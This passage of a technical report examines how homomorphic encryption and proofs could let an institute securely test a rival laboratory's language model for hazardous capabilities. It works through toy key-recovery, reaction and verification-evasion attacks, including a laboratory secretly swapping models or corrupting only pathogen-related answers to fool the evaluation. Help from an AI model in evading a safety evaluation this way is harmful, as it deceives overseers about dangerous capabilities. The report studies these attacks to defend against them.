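The laboratory would still have to take part in each decryption. López-Alt and colleagues prove that no scheme can remove this last step in general, because doing so would give a way to hide the workings of any program, which is known to be impossible. The requirement suits the laboratory, which also uses this step to approve the computation and the other parties whose data went into it.

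### What a decryption gives away

In the toy example, the laboratory's partial decryption reveals its piece of the key. The institute knows that a is 123 and receives 369, so it divides 369 by 123 to get the laboratory's piece, 3. It then adds its own piece, 4, to get the whole key.

To prevent this, each party adds random noise to its partial decryption, a technique called noise flooding or smudging. Suppose each picks a number between −20 and 20. If the laboratory picks 20, it sends 389 instead of 369, and 41 key pieces would now fit what the institute sees. If the institute picks −11, it sends 481. The result is 363 − 389 − 481, or 493, which still rounds to 500. Decryption always works in this example because the total noise is at most 42, and rounding fails only when the noise reaches 50.

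The added noise must also hide the noise already in the ciphertext. Before the laboratory adds its random number, the result is 502. Adding the number gives a result from 482 to 522, whereas a ciphertext without noise would give 480 to 520. If the institute sees 521 or 522, which happens in 2 cases out of 41, it knows that the ciphertext contained noise.

Real schemes need a much smaller probability than that. The scheme that Kanpak and colleagues build on requires the added noise to be 2^(λ/2) times the noise in the ciphertext, where λ is the security level in bits. At the usual level of 128 bits, that is a factor of 2⁶⁴. *Tulva* (2026) explains that the modulus then has to be large enough for both kinds of noise. But a larger modulus weakens the encryption unless the ciphertexts also become longer, and longer ciphertexts make every operation slower. Flooding can therefore slow the whole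 run, even though the parties add the noise only at the end.

### Recovering the key from a CKKS result

CKKS has a further problem because it treats the noise as part of an approximate answer instead of rounding it off. In the toy example, it would return 502, or 5.02, instead of 5. If the laboratory holds the ciphertext and sees this number, it can compute 363 − 502, which is 861 modulo 1,000. Dividing by 123, also modulo 1,000, gives 7, which is the entire key. If the laboratory sees only the rounded 500, the same calculation gives 381, which doesn't reveal the key.

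Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, discovered this attack and tried it on the main open-source CKKS libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. They encrypted random numbers, computed statistics and common functions on them, and decrypted the results. The encryption had well over 256 bits of security by the usual measure. For most settings, they recovered the key in all 100 runs. Each run took between several seconds and a minute, mostly spent generating keys and encrypting.

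The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly. The problem was in the standard definition of secure encryption, which CKKS satisfies but which assumes that the attacker never sees decrypted results. This assumption makes no difference for exact schemes, because an attacker who knows the inputs and the function can work out the result anyway. A decrypted CKKS result also contains noise that the attacker could not have predicted.

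The attack affects only some uses of CKKS, and Jung Hee Cheon, one of the scheme's inventors, soon published a discussion of which ones (Cheon, Hong and Kim's *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, 2020). If the institute holds the only key and keeps the decrypted numbers to itself, the laboratory lacks the decrypted results it needs for the attack. But if the institute announces an unrounded score, the laboratory can recover the key and read every question. In a similar example from OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, several organisations train a model on their combined data, and one of them uses the decrypted model to recover the key and read the others' data.

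Rounding the announced score is enough if one party decrypts alone. In a joint decryption, whoever combines the partial decryptions sees the result before rounding, so the parties have to rely on the noise they add. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) reports that the noise needed to protect the key pieces is larger than that needed to stop Li and Micciancio's attack, so the parties need to add noise only once.

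The parties still have to add enough noise. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024) describes how attackers can recover the key if designers base the flooding on the average noise in a ciphertext, and concludes that designers must base it on the worst case. An attacker can also average the noise away if the parties decrypt the same ciphertext many times with fresh noise each time.

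Kanpak and colleagues found both problems in their own system. It added only eight times the noise of a fresh ciphertext, far less than the noise already in the final ciphertexts. Their software library uses the same value in its tests. They estimate that an attacker could recover the key by repeating one query about 500,000 times. They recommend refusing duplicate queries and raising the added noise to 2²⁵. Since their numbers have a scale of 2⁴⁵, this leaves about 20 bits of precision, and all 150 of their test decryptions gave the right answer. The added noise would still be less than the 2^(λ/2) rule requires. Enough noise to meet the rule would erase the answer at this scale, so they would need larger parameters throughout.

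The score takes only 7 bits, so the laboratory and the institute can tolerate a large loss of precision. They should probably choose parameters that satisfy the full rule and accept the slower computation, because a later agreement can't make the secrets safe again if either side recovers the key.

### What the noise reveals about the weights

The noise in a result also depends on the numbers the laboratory multiplied by. Suppose the institute holds the only key and encrypts two inputs, both equal to 1 and scaled up to 100, with noise of 2 and −1. The laboratory multiplies them by its secret weights, 2 and 3, and adds the products. The institute should learn only that the weights add up to 5. But it decrypts 2 × 102 + 3 × 99 = 501, so it also knows that the noise is now 1. It can then solve w₁ + w₂ = 5 and 2w₁ − w₂ = 1 to find both weights.

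A scheme that prevents this has circuit privacy. The laboratory can get it by flooding the final ciphertext with noise before sending it or, if the two parties decrypt jointly, by adding enough noise to its partial decryption. The modulus must be large enough to hold the extra noise, and in CKKS, which is approximate, the noise also makes the answer less precise.

The attack would be much harder on a language model, where the noise passes through many layers and bootstrapping steps. Kanpak and colleagues leave open whether anyone could carry it out on their system, which has far fewer secret weights. The laboratory should not rely on this difficulty, since the institute chooses the questions and could submit thousands of them.

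### What the key holders cannot see

Splitting the key stops either side from decrypting alone, but the two sides may not know what they are decrypting together. For example, the laboratory could send the institute an encrypted test question instead of the encrypted score it expects.

The system designed by Kanpak and colleagues lets several organisations share the final layer of a classifier that none of them can read. An attacker who controls the server could try to get that layer decrypted by sending the key holders an encrypted row of its weights in place of an encrypted answer. Kanpak and colleagues prove that a key holder cannot tell the two apart by examining the ciphertext. A program that approved encrypted answers noticeably more often than encrypted rows of weights could distinguish between encryptions of two different messages, which secure encryption makes infeasible. An honest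 key holder has to approve the real answer, so it will approve the row of weights with almost exactly the same probability. Kanpak and colleagues conclude that no protocol in which parties decrypt whatever ciphertext the server presents can be secure against a malicious server.

In this setup, one ciphertext holds 2¹⁴ = 16,384 numbers. An outside host with a billion encrypted weights would need about 61,000 false decryption requests to get them all. The questions are much more exposed, because at one number per token, a single ciphertext could hold more than 160 questions of 100 tokens each. The laboratory could use FHE to pack them together before asking for decryption.

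The key holders could probably limit the damage if, before decrypting each ciphertext, each of them multiplied it by a public mask that turns every number except the first into zero. A false request would then yield one number instead of 16,384, and the flooding could remove all but a few bits of that number. But this would not help the institute check whether the number was the true score.

Before the parties jointly decrypt a result, they need evidence of how its ciphertext was made. Kanpak and colleagues suggest that a checker could repeat the encrypted computation and compare the two ciphertexts bit for bit. This works if every step is deterministic, including the bootstrapping, and if the parties add the flooding noise only after the comparison. The checker never sees plaintext, but it needs the encrypted weights as well as the encrypted questions.

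The laboratory might refuse to give the institute even encrypted weights, because the institute could store them and try to steal the laboratory's piece of the key later. Repeating the computation also doubles an already large amount of computing. Instead, the party that runs the computation can attach a proof that it ran the agreed one. The institute needs this proof for secrecy as well as accuracy. Cheon and Jang (2025) warn in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* that an attacker who can alter ciphertexts undetected can learn secrets from the decrypted results.

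### Who can refuse or delay the release

If the key has two pieces and decryption needs both, either government can delay or block the score by withholding its partial decryption. It can also claim to have lost its piece, and then nobody can ever decrypt the result. The fairness problem remains, because whichever side receives the other's partial decryption first can read the score first.

A neutral state could hold a third piece. The effect depends on how many pieces a decryption needs:

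| Pieces needed | Who can decrypt | Who can block the score |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's key only | The institute | The institute |
| Two of two | Both rivals together | Either rival |
| Two of three | Any two holders, without the third | Only two holders together |
| Three of three | All three together | Any one holder |

Flooding is harder when two of the three key holders are enough to decrypt. In the usual method, the holders multiply their partial decryptions by fixed fractions before adding them. If holders 1 and 3 of the three decrypt, the fractions are 3/2 and −1/2. Modulo the prime 1,009, these are 506 and 504, so noise of 1 grows to about 500 and ruins the result. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) discusses this problem. If the holders know which two will decrypt, each can multiply its key piece by its fraction first and add the noise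 afterwards. Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux (2022), in *An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, built a scheme that needs only some of the key holders to decrypt and no trusted party to hand out the key pieces.

If any two of the three key holders can decrypt the results, the laboratory cannot suppress a bad score by withholding its piece of the key. But the institute and the neutral state could also decrypt anything else encrypted under the joint key without the laboratory's consent or knowledge. If they had copies of the encrypted weights, they could read those too.

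The laboratory can avoid this by keeping its weights in plaintext on its own machines, so that only the questions and the score are under the joint key. The institute and the neutral state then cannot get access to the weights by colluding, as long as the laboratory floods the encrypted score with noise before sending it. The institute faces a greater risk, because the neutral state could help the laboratory read the questions.

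If the weights have to be encrypted, requiring all three parties to decrypt seems safer. No two parties could read anything without the third. The neutral state could repeat the encrypted computation and refuse to decrypt if the ciphertexts differ, so the laboratory would not have to give the institute its encrypted weights. But any of the three governments could delay the score, and a rival could stop the test by persuading or pressuring only the neutral one.

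The neutral state does not need to learn the score. In the system of Kanpak and colleagues, the key holders convert the encrypted result into a ciphertext under the recipient's key, so they can help release it without reading it.

Even if two of the three key holders are enough to decrypt the score, the laboratory can still delay the result if it runs the computation. If it never finishes, the other two have no encrypted score to decrypt. A rule that counts interrupted runs as failed tests would therefore need a deadline for delivering the encrypted score.

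## Proving that the encrypted computation was the agreed one

Plain FHE doesn't let the institute check what the laboratory did with the encrypted questions, so a laboratory that meets the deadline may still return the wrong result. It might have run the agreed model, skipped half the layers, or ignored the questions and encrypted its own answer under the institute's public key.

The simplest way for the laboratory to cheat is to run a different model. Suppose the agreed model can help with making a pathogen. The laboratory could run the encrypted questions through a small, harmless model instead, which would also take much less computing. The institute would decrypt fluent answers that are wrong about biology and report a low score. Ciphertexts have the same format whichever model produced them, so the institute could not use them to detect the switch.

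The laboratory can also alter a true result. FHE ciphertexts are malleable, meaning that anyone can turn an encryption of one message into an encryption of a related message without the key. In the toy scheme from the previous section, the key is 7, all arithmetic is modulo 1,000, and each point of the score counts as 100. The pair (123, 363) encrypts a score of 5. If the laboratory subtracts 200 from the second number, the pair decrypts to 302, or a score of 3. No FHE scheme can rule this out, because computing on ciphertexts requires malleability.

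### How a false result can expose the questions

Most FHE research assumes that the server follows the protocol. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) warns that both secrecy and accuracy depend on this assumption. Decryption combines the ciphertext with the secret key, so a malicious server can construct a ciphertext that decrypts to the key.

In the toy scheme, the laboratory could return the pair (900, 0). The institute computes 0 − 900 × 7, which is 700 modulo 1,000, and reads this as a score of 7, which is also its secret key. If it announces the score, the laboratory learns the key and can read every question. The zero might make the institute suspicious, but the laboratory can hide it by adding an encryption of 0, such as (200, 399). The sum is (100, 399), which looks like any other ciphertext and decrypts to 699, or 7 after rounding.

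The laboratory doesn't even need to see the score. In a reaction attack, it sends ciphertexts that decrypt wrongly for some keys and correctly for others, and watches how the key holder responds. Suppose it knows that the key is between 0 and 9, that the right answer to one item is 5, and that the institute will ask for a rerun if it gets anything else. Three ciphertexts are then enough to find the key:

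| Ciphertext | Decrypts to | Institute reads | Response | What the laboratory learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (989, 500) | 577 | 6 | Asks for a rerun | The key is at least 5 |
| (992, 500) | 556 | 6 | Asks for a rerun | The key is at least 7 |
| (993, 500) | 549 | 5 | None | The key is at most 7 |

A real key contains thousands of numbers, so the laboratory would need many more responses to recover it. But Viand and colleagues cite practical key-recovery attacks on all the major FHE schemes, and a test with thousands of questions gives the laboratory many chances to attempt one. The institute should therefore withhold its responses until the whole test is over, and use a new key for the next test.

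In *Retained Encrypted Search with Certified Split Joins*, Litchev and Ouyang (2026) adopt a stricter rule for searching an encrypted database. The key holder decrypts a result only if a protected program has signed it as the complete output of the agreed computation, and tries each decryption at most once. They note that an unconstrained server can sign anything, so the signature has to come from attested hardware or be replaced by a sound proof.

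### Proving every step

To make a succinct proof, the laboratory writes the encrypted computation as a long list of equations and produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. The institute can check this proof without repeating the computation. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

Such proofs can be short because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. Suppose the laboratory has to multiply 2 + 3x by 1 + 4x modulo 101. The right product is 2 + 11x + 12x², but the laboratory claims 2 + 10x + 12x². The institute picks a random value for x, multiplies the values of the two factors there, and compares the result with the value of the claimed product. These agree only at x = 0, so the false claim has a 1 in 101 chance of passing. Real systems choose from far more than 101 values. The laboratory has to commit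 to its polynomials before it learns the point. Ciphertexts consist of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so a check at one random point can replace thousands of comparisons.

The laboratory must prove that its weights lie in an agreed range, as well as that it did the arithmetic correctly. Viand and colleagues consider a layer that computes x·w₁ + w₂, where x is the encrypted question and the weights are secret. Without a limit on the weights, the laboratory can set w₁ to 0 and w₂ to whatever it likes, and then truthfully prove that the layer's output is w₂. It can also use weights so large that the noise overflows, which makes reaction attacks possible again. To stop the laboratory from switching models, the proof must also show that the weights match an earlier commitment.

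Their construction has two limits that matter when the parties are rivals. First, it protects the questions from a malicious laboratory, but it protects the weights only if the institute generates its keys and encrypts its questions honestly. Viand and colleagues think that making the institute prove this would take too much computation to be practical in most settings. Second, both sides have to know the circuit, as in MPC. Hiding the model's architecture would require a universal circuit, which takes the real circuit as a secret input, and they expect this to be infeasible in most cases.

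Viand and colleagues measured the overhead on three very small computations. In the largest, the server subtracts its secret number from the client's encrypted one, squares the difference, performs one step to control the noise, and floods the result with extra noise. Without a proof, the FHE computation took 0.014 seconds. Proving the result with Groth16 took 634 seconds, about 45,000 times as long, although the client could check the proof in 2 milliseconds. Groth16 also needs a one-time trusted setup, which took another 642 seconds. Anyone who knows the random numbers used in this setup can forge proofs, so Viand and colleagues suggest that the two parties use maliciously secure MPC to generate them jointly. Two proof systems that don't need a trusted setup took 84 and 145 minutes.

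None of these computations included bootstrapping. *Towards Verifiable FHE in Practice* (Thibault and Walter, 2024) gave the first practical proof of a full bootstrapping operation, using TFHE, a scheme designed mainly for logic on small values. Producing the proof for a single bootstrapping took just under 20 minutes. The proof was about 200 kB and took less than 10 milliseconds to check.

Later work has concentrated on reducing this overhead. *Northstar* (Zhu, Eloul and colleagues, 2026) traces much of it to software's use of two forms for a ciphertext's polynomials. One form makes multiplication fast, and the other shows whether the coefficients are small. Earlier proofs repeated the whole conversion between the two, but *Northstar* checks at a random point that both forms describe the same polynomial. It reports that this makes proofs short and fast to produce and check, while the best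 earlier method did worse on at least one of these measures. *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (Deo and Thibault, 2026) instead folds the claims about successive steps into one running claim. Both papers prove that TFHE's bootstrapping was done correctly, but most encrypted language models use CKKS.

### How far the proofs are from a transformer layer

Encryption makes a computation much larger. In the CKKS setting used in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026), a ciphertext contains two polynomials, each with 8,192 coefficients of 135 bits, or about 138 kB per polynomial. Other common settings need up to 600 kB per polynomial.

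Proving that two ordinary numbers were multiplied correctly takes one equation. To prove a multiplication of two ciphertexts, the laboratory has to prove four products of these huge polynomials, as well as the steps that then shrink the result and control its noise. One ciphertext can hold 4,096 numbers, which spreads this work over many multiplications, but only if the computation uses all 4,096 places.

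The rounding steps are especially hard to prove because proof systems work best with addition and multiplication. To prove that 502 ÷ 100 rounds to 5, the laboratory shows that 502 = 5 × 100 + 2 and that the remainder is in the allowed range. Without this range proof, the laboratory could claim an answer of 3 with a remainder of 202. In Cascudo and colleagues' 2025 framework, each range proof involved data thousands of times larger than the numbers it checked. Their new packing method removes this expansion.

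They tested the method on three small neural networks, each with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. The only nonlinear operation is squaring.

| Neurons in the hidden layers | Weights | Encrypted multiplications | Time to make the range proofs | Size of the proof of the circuit's wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 16 | 1,504 | 48 | 1 min 24 s | 159 MiB |
| 64 and 16 | 2,976 | 80 | 2 min 47 s | 159 MiB |
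| 128 and 64 | 12,160 | 192 | 5 min 54 s | 163 MiB |

The times are for a single processor thread. Cascudo and colleagues estimate that their earlier framework would take at least 1 hour 20 minutes for the largest network, even with up to 48 threads. They measured the range proofs in full but estimated the other parts from their building blocks. They have not yet timed a complete check by the verifier, though each building block takes less than two seconds.

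A laboratory could not use this system yet, because the proofs are not zero-knowledge and might reveal something about the weights. Cascudo and colleagues expect standard techniques to fix this.

These networks are also far smaller than a single transformer layer, the unit that most language models repeat dozens of times. A layer that represents each token with 768 numbers, which is small by current standards, typically has about 12 × 768² ≈ 7 million weights, nearly 600 times as many as the largest network in the table. The layer also multiplies encrypted numbers by each other to relate the tokens, and its nonlinear functions need much longer chains of multiplications than a single squaring. A model with many such layers needs bootstrapping. Zhu and colleagues note that the 2025 framework does not support it, and the tests in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* don't include it.

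### Hiding checks among the questions

Checking with a homomorphic authenticator takes much less computation. The institute attaches a secret tag to each input, the laboratory computes on the tags along with the data, and the institute then checks that the final tag fits the result. But only the institute can make valid tags. Viand and colleagues point out that this rules out such schemes wherever the server supplies its own inputs, as the laboratory does with its model's weights.

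*Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (2022) presents two authenticators that hide test values among the real data. According to Cheon and Jang, the authenticators multiply the resources FHE needs by a factor between 1 and some tens, depending on the circuit. Succinct proofs add far more overhead. The security claim assumes that the server never learns the decrypted result or whether the check succeeded, so it does not cover reaction attacks.

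One of the two encodings represents the real input and a test value as two points on a line. Suppose the real input is 5 and the institute secretly places a test value of 11 at Y = 2. It encrypts the coefficients of 5 + 3Y, which equals 5 at Y = 0 and 11 at Y = 2. To square the input, the laboratory squares the whole expression and gets 25 + 30Y + 9Y². At Y = 2 this equals 121, or 11², so the institute accepts 25, the value at Y = 0, as the result.

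Cheon and Jang found a way to defeat this check without learning the secret position. Let F be the honest result and G a false one, and suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101. The laboratory returns

H(Y) = G(Y) + (F(Y) − G(Y)) × Y¹⁰⁰.

Every whole number from 1 to 100 equals 1 modulo 101 when raised to the power of 100. H therefore equals F at the secret position and passes the check. At Y = 0, H equals G, so the institute accepts the false result.

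The other encoding fills half the places in a ciphertext with test values and the other half with copies of the real input, in a secret order. With four places, the institute might encrypt (v₁, m, m, v₂). It accepts the result if the test values give the outputs it expects and the copies agree. The laboratory can't see which places hold the copies, but it can compare the places under encryption to get an encrypted (0, 1, 1, 0), which marks the copies. It can then put false results in the marked places and true ones in the rest. Both attacks succeed every time if the scheme is fully homomorphic.

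Using several secret keys prevents the direct comparison, but Cheon and Jang still found an attack that succeeds with probability greater than 1 / (e × (1 + n/2)), where n is the number of places and e ≈ 2.718. For n = 32, this bound is about 2%. Such a scheme might deter a covert party, but it could not stop a malicious one.

To use hidden test values, the institute also has to know the right outputs in advance, which is difficult because it does not have the model. In a protocol by Albrecht and colleagues for computing a keyed function on hidden inputs, the server publishes a few test values and proves that their outputs are correct. The client mixes 10 of these with 11 copies of each of its 105 real inputs, so the server does about 11 evaluations per answer. The protocol was designed for a chance of undetected cheating of about 2⁻⁸⁰.

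Cheon and Jang's attack succeeds 70.2% of the time. Under encryption, the server evaluates a function that selects one in 32 of the possible inputs, and it changes the results for those inputs. The results for all copies of an input change in the same way, so they still agree. The attack succeeds if the function selects none of the ten test values, which has a probability of (31/32)¹⁰, or about 73%, and at least one of the 105 real inputs, which has a probability of about 96%. The product is roughly 70%.

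This kind of attack seems especially dangerous for the institute. A laboratory could run a program that recognises encrypted questions about pathogens and gives wrong answers only to those. Hidden questions on other subjects would not expose it, so they would have to cover the same hazardous material as the real ones, and the laboratory would already have seen them when it proved the outputs.

Another group of schemes computes the proof itself under encryption. This can be faster than proving the ciphertext arithmetic, but Cascudo and colleagues explain that it does not work with CKKS. Only the key holder can check such a proof directly, and Zhu and colleagues add that the method leaks at least one bit of the encrypted data.

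### Integrity from MPC or attestation

Maliciously secure MPC doesn't need a separate proof, because the protocol includes checks such as the authenticated shares described earlier. But the institute must take part throughout. Viand and colleagues note that most of these techniques rely on interaction, so they don't transfer to FHE, where the laboratory computes alone.

Attestation can show that the laboratory ran the agreed FHE program. In tests by Viand and colleagues, the largest FHE computation took 1.26 seconds inside an Intel enclave, which was 90 times as long as plain FHE but about 500 times faster than making the Groth16 proof. Argos also uses attested hardware to check FHE. Viand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that attestation had mostly resisted practical attacks, even though attackers had repeatedly broken the secrecy of enclaves. That record is less reassuring if the laboratory's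 government has the chip and years to attack it.

| Source of integrity | What the institute must assume | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct proof | The proof system is sound and nobody kept the secrets from any trusted setup | Anyone, if the proof is publicly verifiable |
| Maliciously secure MPC between the two parties | The cryptography is sound and its own computers are secure | The participants |
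| Attestation | The manufacturer is honest and nobody has broken the chip or stolen its signing key | Anyone who trusts the manufacturer |

Public verifiability is useful when the parties are rivals, because neutral governments could confirm that the laboratory ran the agreed computation. They would still need evidence that the institute decrypted the result honestly.

Until succinct proofs take far less computation to produce, the two governments would probably do better to have a neutral state repeat the encrypted computation, as described earlier, if the laboratory will let that state hold the encrypted weights.

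## Measured cost of homomorphic encryption on language models

A neutral state can repeat an encrypted test only if one run finishes in a reasonable time. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one Nvidia H100 chip took 94.5 seconds to run Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion weights, on 128 encrypted tokens, enough for a short multiple-choice question. Without encryption, the same forward pass takes about 0.03 seconds on this chip, according to *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Encryption therefore made it about 3,000 times slower.

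This is the time for plain FHE, without any proof that the laboratory ran the agreed computation.

### One layer under encryption

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, describe THEMIS, software that runs all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. Each layer represents a token as 4,096 numbers, so a 128-token input needs 524,288 numbers. A ciphertext has 32,768 slots for numbers. With one number per slot, the input fills 16 ciphertexts.

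The layer first normalises its input by dividing each token's numbers by their typical size. Under CKKS, this requires a polynomial that approximates 1/√x. In THEMIS, the degree of this polynomial (its highest power of x) averages about 250.

Next, the layer multiplies the result by three weight matrices to get each token's query, key and value, which are lists of numbers. Matrix products are awkward in CKKS because an operation can only combine numbers in the same slot. The laboratory therefore has to rotate ciphertexts, which shifts all their numbers by the same number of slots. Suppose the input is (5, 6) and the rows of the weight matrix are (1, 2) and (3, 4). The laboratory multiplies (5, 6) by one diagonal of the matrix, (1, 4), and gets (5, 24). It then rotates the input to (6, 5), multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), and gets (12, 15). Adding the two results gives (17, 39),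 the product of the matrix and the input.

Each rotation also changes which key decrypts the ciphertext. The laboratory reverses this change using large evaluation keys that the institute has to supply in advance. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* that these keys take up about 20 GB for BERT-Base, a 2018 model with about 110 million weights that classifies text but does not write it.

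The layer then multiplies queries by keys to score how much each token should influence each of the others. Both depend on the secret question, so the laboratory has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. This takes much more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted weights.

Softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Polynomials approximate eˣ well only over a short range, so THEMIS first divides the scores by a power of two and later reverses this with a method from Cho and colleagues. If a set of scores gives the proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, doubling the scores gives

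pᵢ² / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

For example, the squares of 2/3 and 1/3 are 4/9 and 1/9. Dividing them by their sum, 5/9, gives 0.8 and 0.2, which are the right proportions for scores twice as large. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two doublings, but the last layer needs five. Each doubling needs another polynomial for the division.

The layer uses these proportions to average the values, multiplies the result by another weight matrix and normalises again. Finally, a feed-forward network expands each token to 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function called SiLU and shrinks them back to 4,096. SiLU also needs a polynomial approximation.

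All these polynomials use up multiplicative depth, the number of successive multiplications a ciphertext allows before it needs bootstrapping. Gong and colleagues' system, AEGIS, has 35 levels. Bootstrapping takes 14, which leaves 21 for the model. Softmax needs 16 and the activation function 14, so the 21 levels cannot hold both. Each layer of BERT-Base has four bootstrapping stages, each of which refreshes many ciphertexts. Jayashankar and colleagues count 997 bootstrapping operations for all of BERT-Base and 5,890 for Llama-3-8B. Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues (2026) point out that more precise approximations use up the depth faster and so require more bootstrapping.

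### Where the time goes

Fan and colleagues timed the steps of one middle layer of Llama-3-8B on an H100. They compared THEMIS with their own adaptation of THOR, a system that Moon and colleagues published in 2025 for BERT-Base. The two differ mainly in how they arrange numbers in slots.

| Step | THOR's arrangement (seconds) | THEMIS (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Queries, keys and values | 5.71 | 1.09 |
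| Attention scores, softmax and averaging | 11.70 | 1.40 |
| Matrix product after attention | 5.42 | 0.24 |
| Feed-forward network | 27.24 | 4.32 |
| Rearranging slots | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| Bootstrapping | 5.10 | 2.30 |
| Other | 4.56 | 0.01 |
| Total | 60.87 | 11.12 |

Much of the time in THOR's arrangement goes into preparing the weights. They stay unencrypted, but the laboratory must convert them into polynomials before multiplying ciphertexts by them. THOR's arrangement needs 425,984 of these polynomials for each layer of Llama-3-8B. In another layer that Fan and colleagues timed, preparing the polynomials took 30.33 of the 41.37 seconds spent multiplying by weights. THEMIS uses each polynomial for several ciphertexts, which cuts the preparation to 1.07 seconds.

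The laboratory could convert all the weights in advance, but Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that the converted weights would take up 112 terabytes. Their Cerium software uses repeating patterns in these weights to compress them to 982 gigabytes without losing information. This still exceeds a graphics processor's memory, so Cerium loads each layer's weights shortly before it needs them.

The measured share of running time spent on bootstrapping varies widely, although Zirilli and colleagues write that bootstrapping dominates. The share is under 5% in AEGIS, about 8% in THOR's arrangement and 21% in THEMIS. For Cerium, multiplying the number of bootstrapping operations by the time for one gives about 35% on a single B200 chip. The share seems to rise as engineers speed up the matrix products, so further progress will probably depend more on faster bootstrapping.

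### Times for whole models

Two 2025 systems, THOR and MOAI, both ran BERT-Base on 128 encrypted tokens. Fan and colleagues describe THOR's time as that of an end-to-end run, but Jayashankar and colleagues class THOR with systems that add up the times of separate components. Jayashankar and colleagues also scaled up an estimate for an earlier system, NEXUS, from 8 tokens to 128.

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) encrypts only the last 128 tokens of a 4,096-token input and processes the rest as plaintext.

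A dash in the table means that the paper reporting the time gives no comparison or score. The RTX chips are for desktop computers and the others are for data centres.

| System | Model | Input tokens | Hardware | Time | Accuracy against plaintext | Basis of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-Base | 128 | 1 A100 | 602 s | – | Accounts differ |
| MOAI | BERT-Base | 128 | 1 H200 | 141 s | – | Reported by Fan and colleagues |
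| AEGIS | BERT-Base | 128 | 4 A100s | 193 s | 92.3% encrypted, on a test of classifying sentiment | Measured |
| AEGIS | BERT-Base | 2,048 | 4 A100s | 5,036 s | As above | Measured |
| Cerium | BERT-Base | 128 | 8 B200s | 8.8 s | 69.3% both ways, on a test of logical inference | Measured |
| TurboFHE | BERT-Base | 128 | 8 RTX 5090s | 8.1 s | – | Measured |
| NEXUS | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 4 A100s | 13,271 s | – | Projected |
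| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 4,096, of which 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s | No loss in an unencrypted simulation of the errors | Measured |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 B200s | 43 s | Checked on multiple-choice questions | Measured |
| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 366 s | Slight loss from the polynomials alone | Measured |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | Error of 0.035% in the last layer's output | Measured |
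| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 H100s | 25.3 s | As above | Measured |

Better software has cut the time to run BERT-Base under homomorphic encryption on a single A100 from 602 seconds with THOR to 66 with Cerium and 25 with TurboFHE.

For Llama-3-8B on one H100, TurboFHE is about four times as fast as Cerium or THEMIS. The gain seems to come mostly from a different way of doing the encrypted arithmetic, which You and colleagues rebuilt from a description by Park and colleagues. TurboFHE's main innovation, a program that automatically divides the work among several chips, does not explain the difference. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's method in both TurboFHE and Cerium, each system took about 10.6 seconds per layer on one H100.

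Adding chips has less effect. Eight H100s run Llama-3-8B only 3.7 times as fast as one, because many steps can't start until earlier ones finish and the chips must exchange very large ciphertexts. Gong and colleagues calculate that sending 1,024 tokens from one chip to another takes about 2 MB unencrypted and 1.3 GB encrypted.

### Errors that could change a safety score

The polynomials and the noise in CKKS make an encrypted model slightly different from the original. To measure the effect of the polynomials, Fan and colleagues ran the model with them, but without encryption, on 1,016 tokens of Wikipedia text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. On average, the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability. The paper has only placeholders for the encrypted model's perplexity, but three encrypted runs on another input all gave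 the expected next token.

Errors this small matter only when two answers have nearly equal scores. Values outside the range the laboratory designed its polynomials for are much more dangerous. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ well near zero. At x = −0.5 it gives 0.625, and the true value is 0.607. At x = −10 it gives 41, but the true value is about 0.00005. In softmax, a token that should have almost no influence could then outweigh all the others.

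Language models make this problem worse because a few of their internal numbers are far larger than the rest. The laboratory can widen the range to include these outliers, but it then needs higher-degree polynomials, which use more depth and take longer. Bootstrapping must also be more precise.

Park and colleagues reduce the outliers in two ways. They put a few fixed tokens before the input, because the largest values tend to arise at the start of a text. They also rotate the model's internal coordinates, which is unrelated to rotating slots. This can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value. They adjust the weights to match, so the rotation does not alter the model's answers, though the extra tokens could alter them slightly.

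Neither method guarantees that every input stays in range. Fan and colleagues set their ranges from ordinary text and widen them by a factor of 1.2. Values from a second collection of text were usually about the same size, but differed in some layers. Fan and colleagues warn that other inputs could still go out of range.

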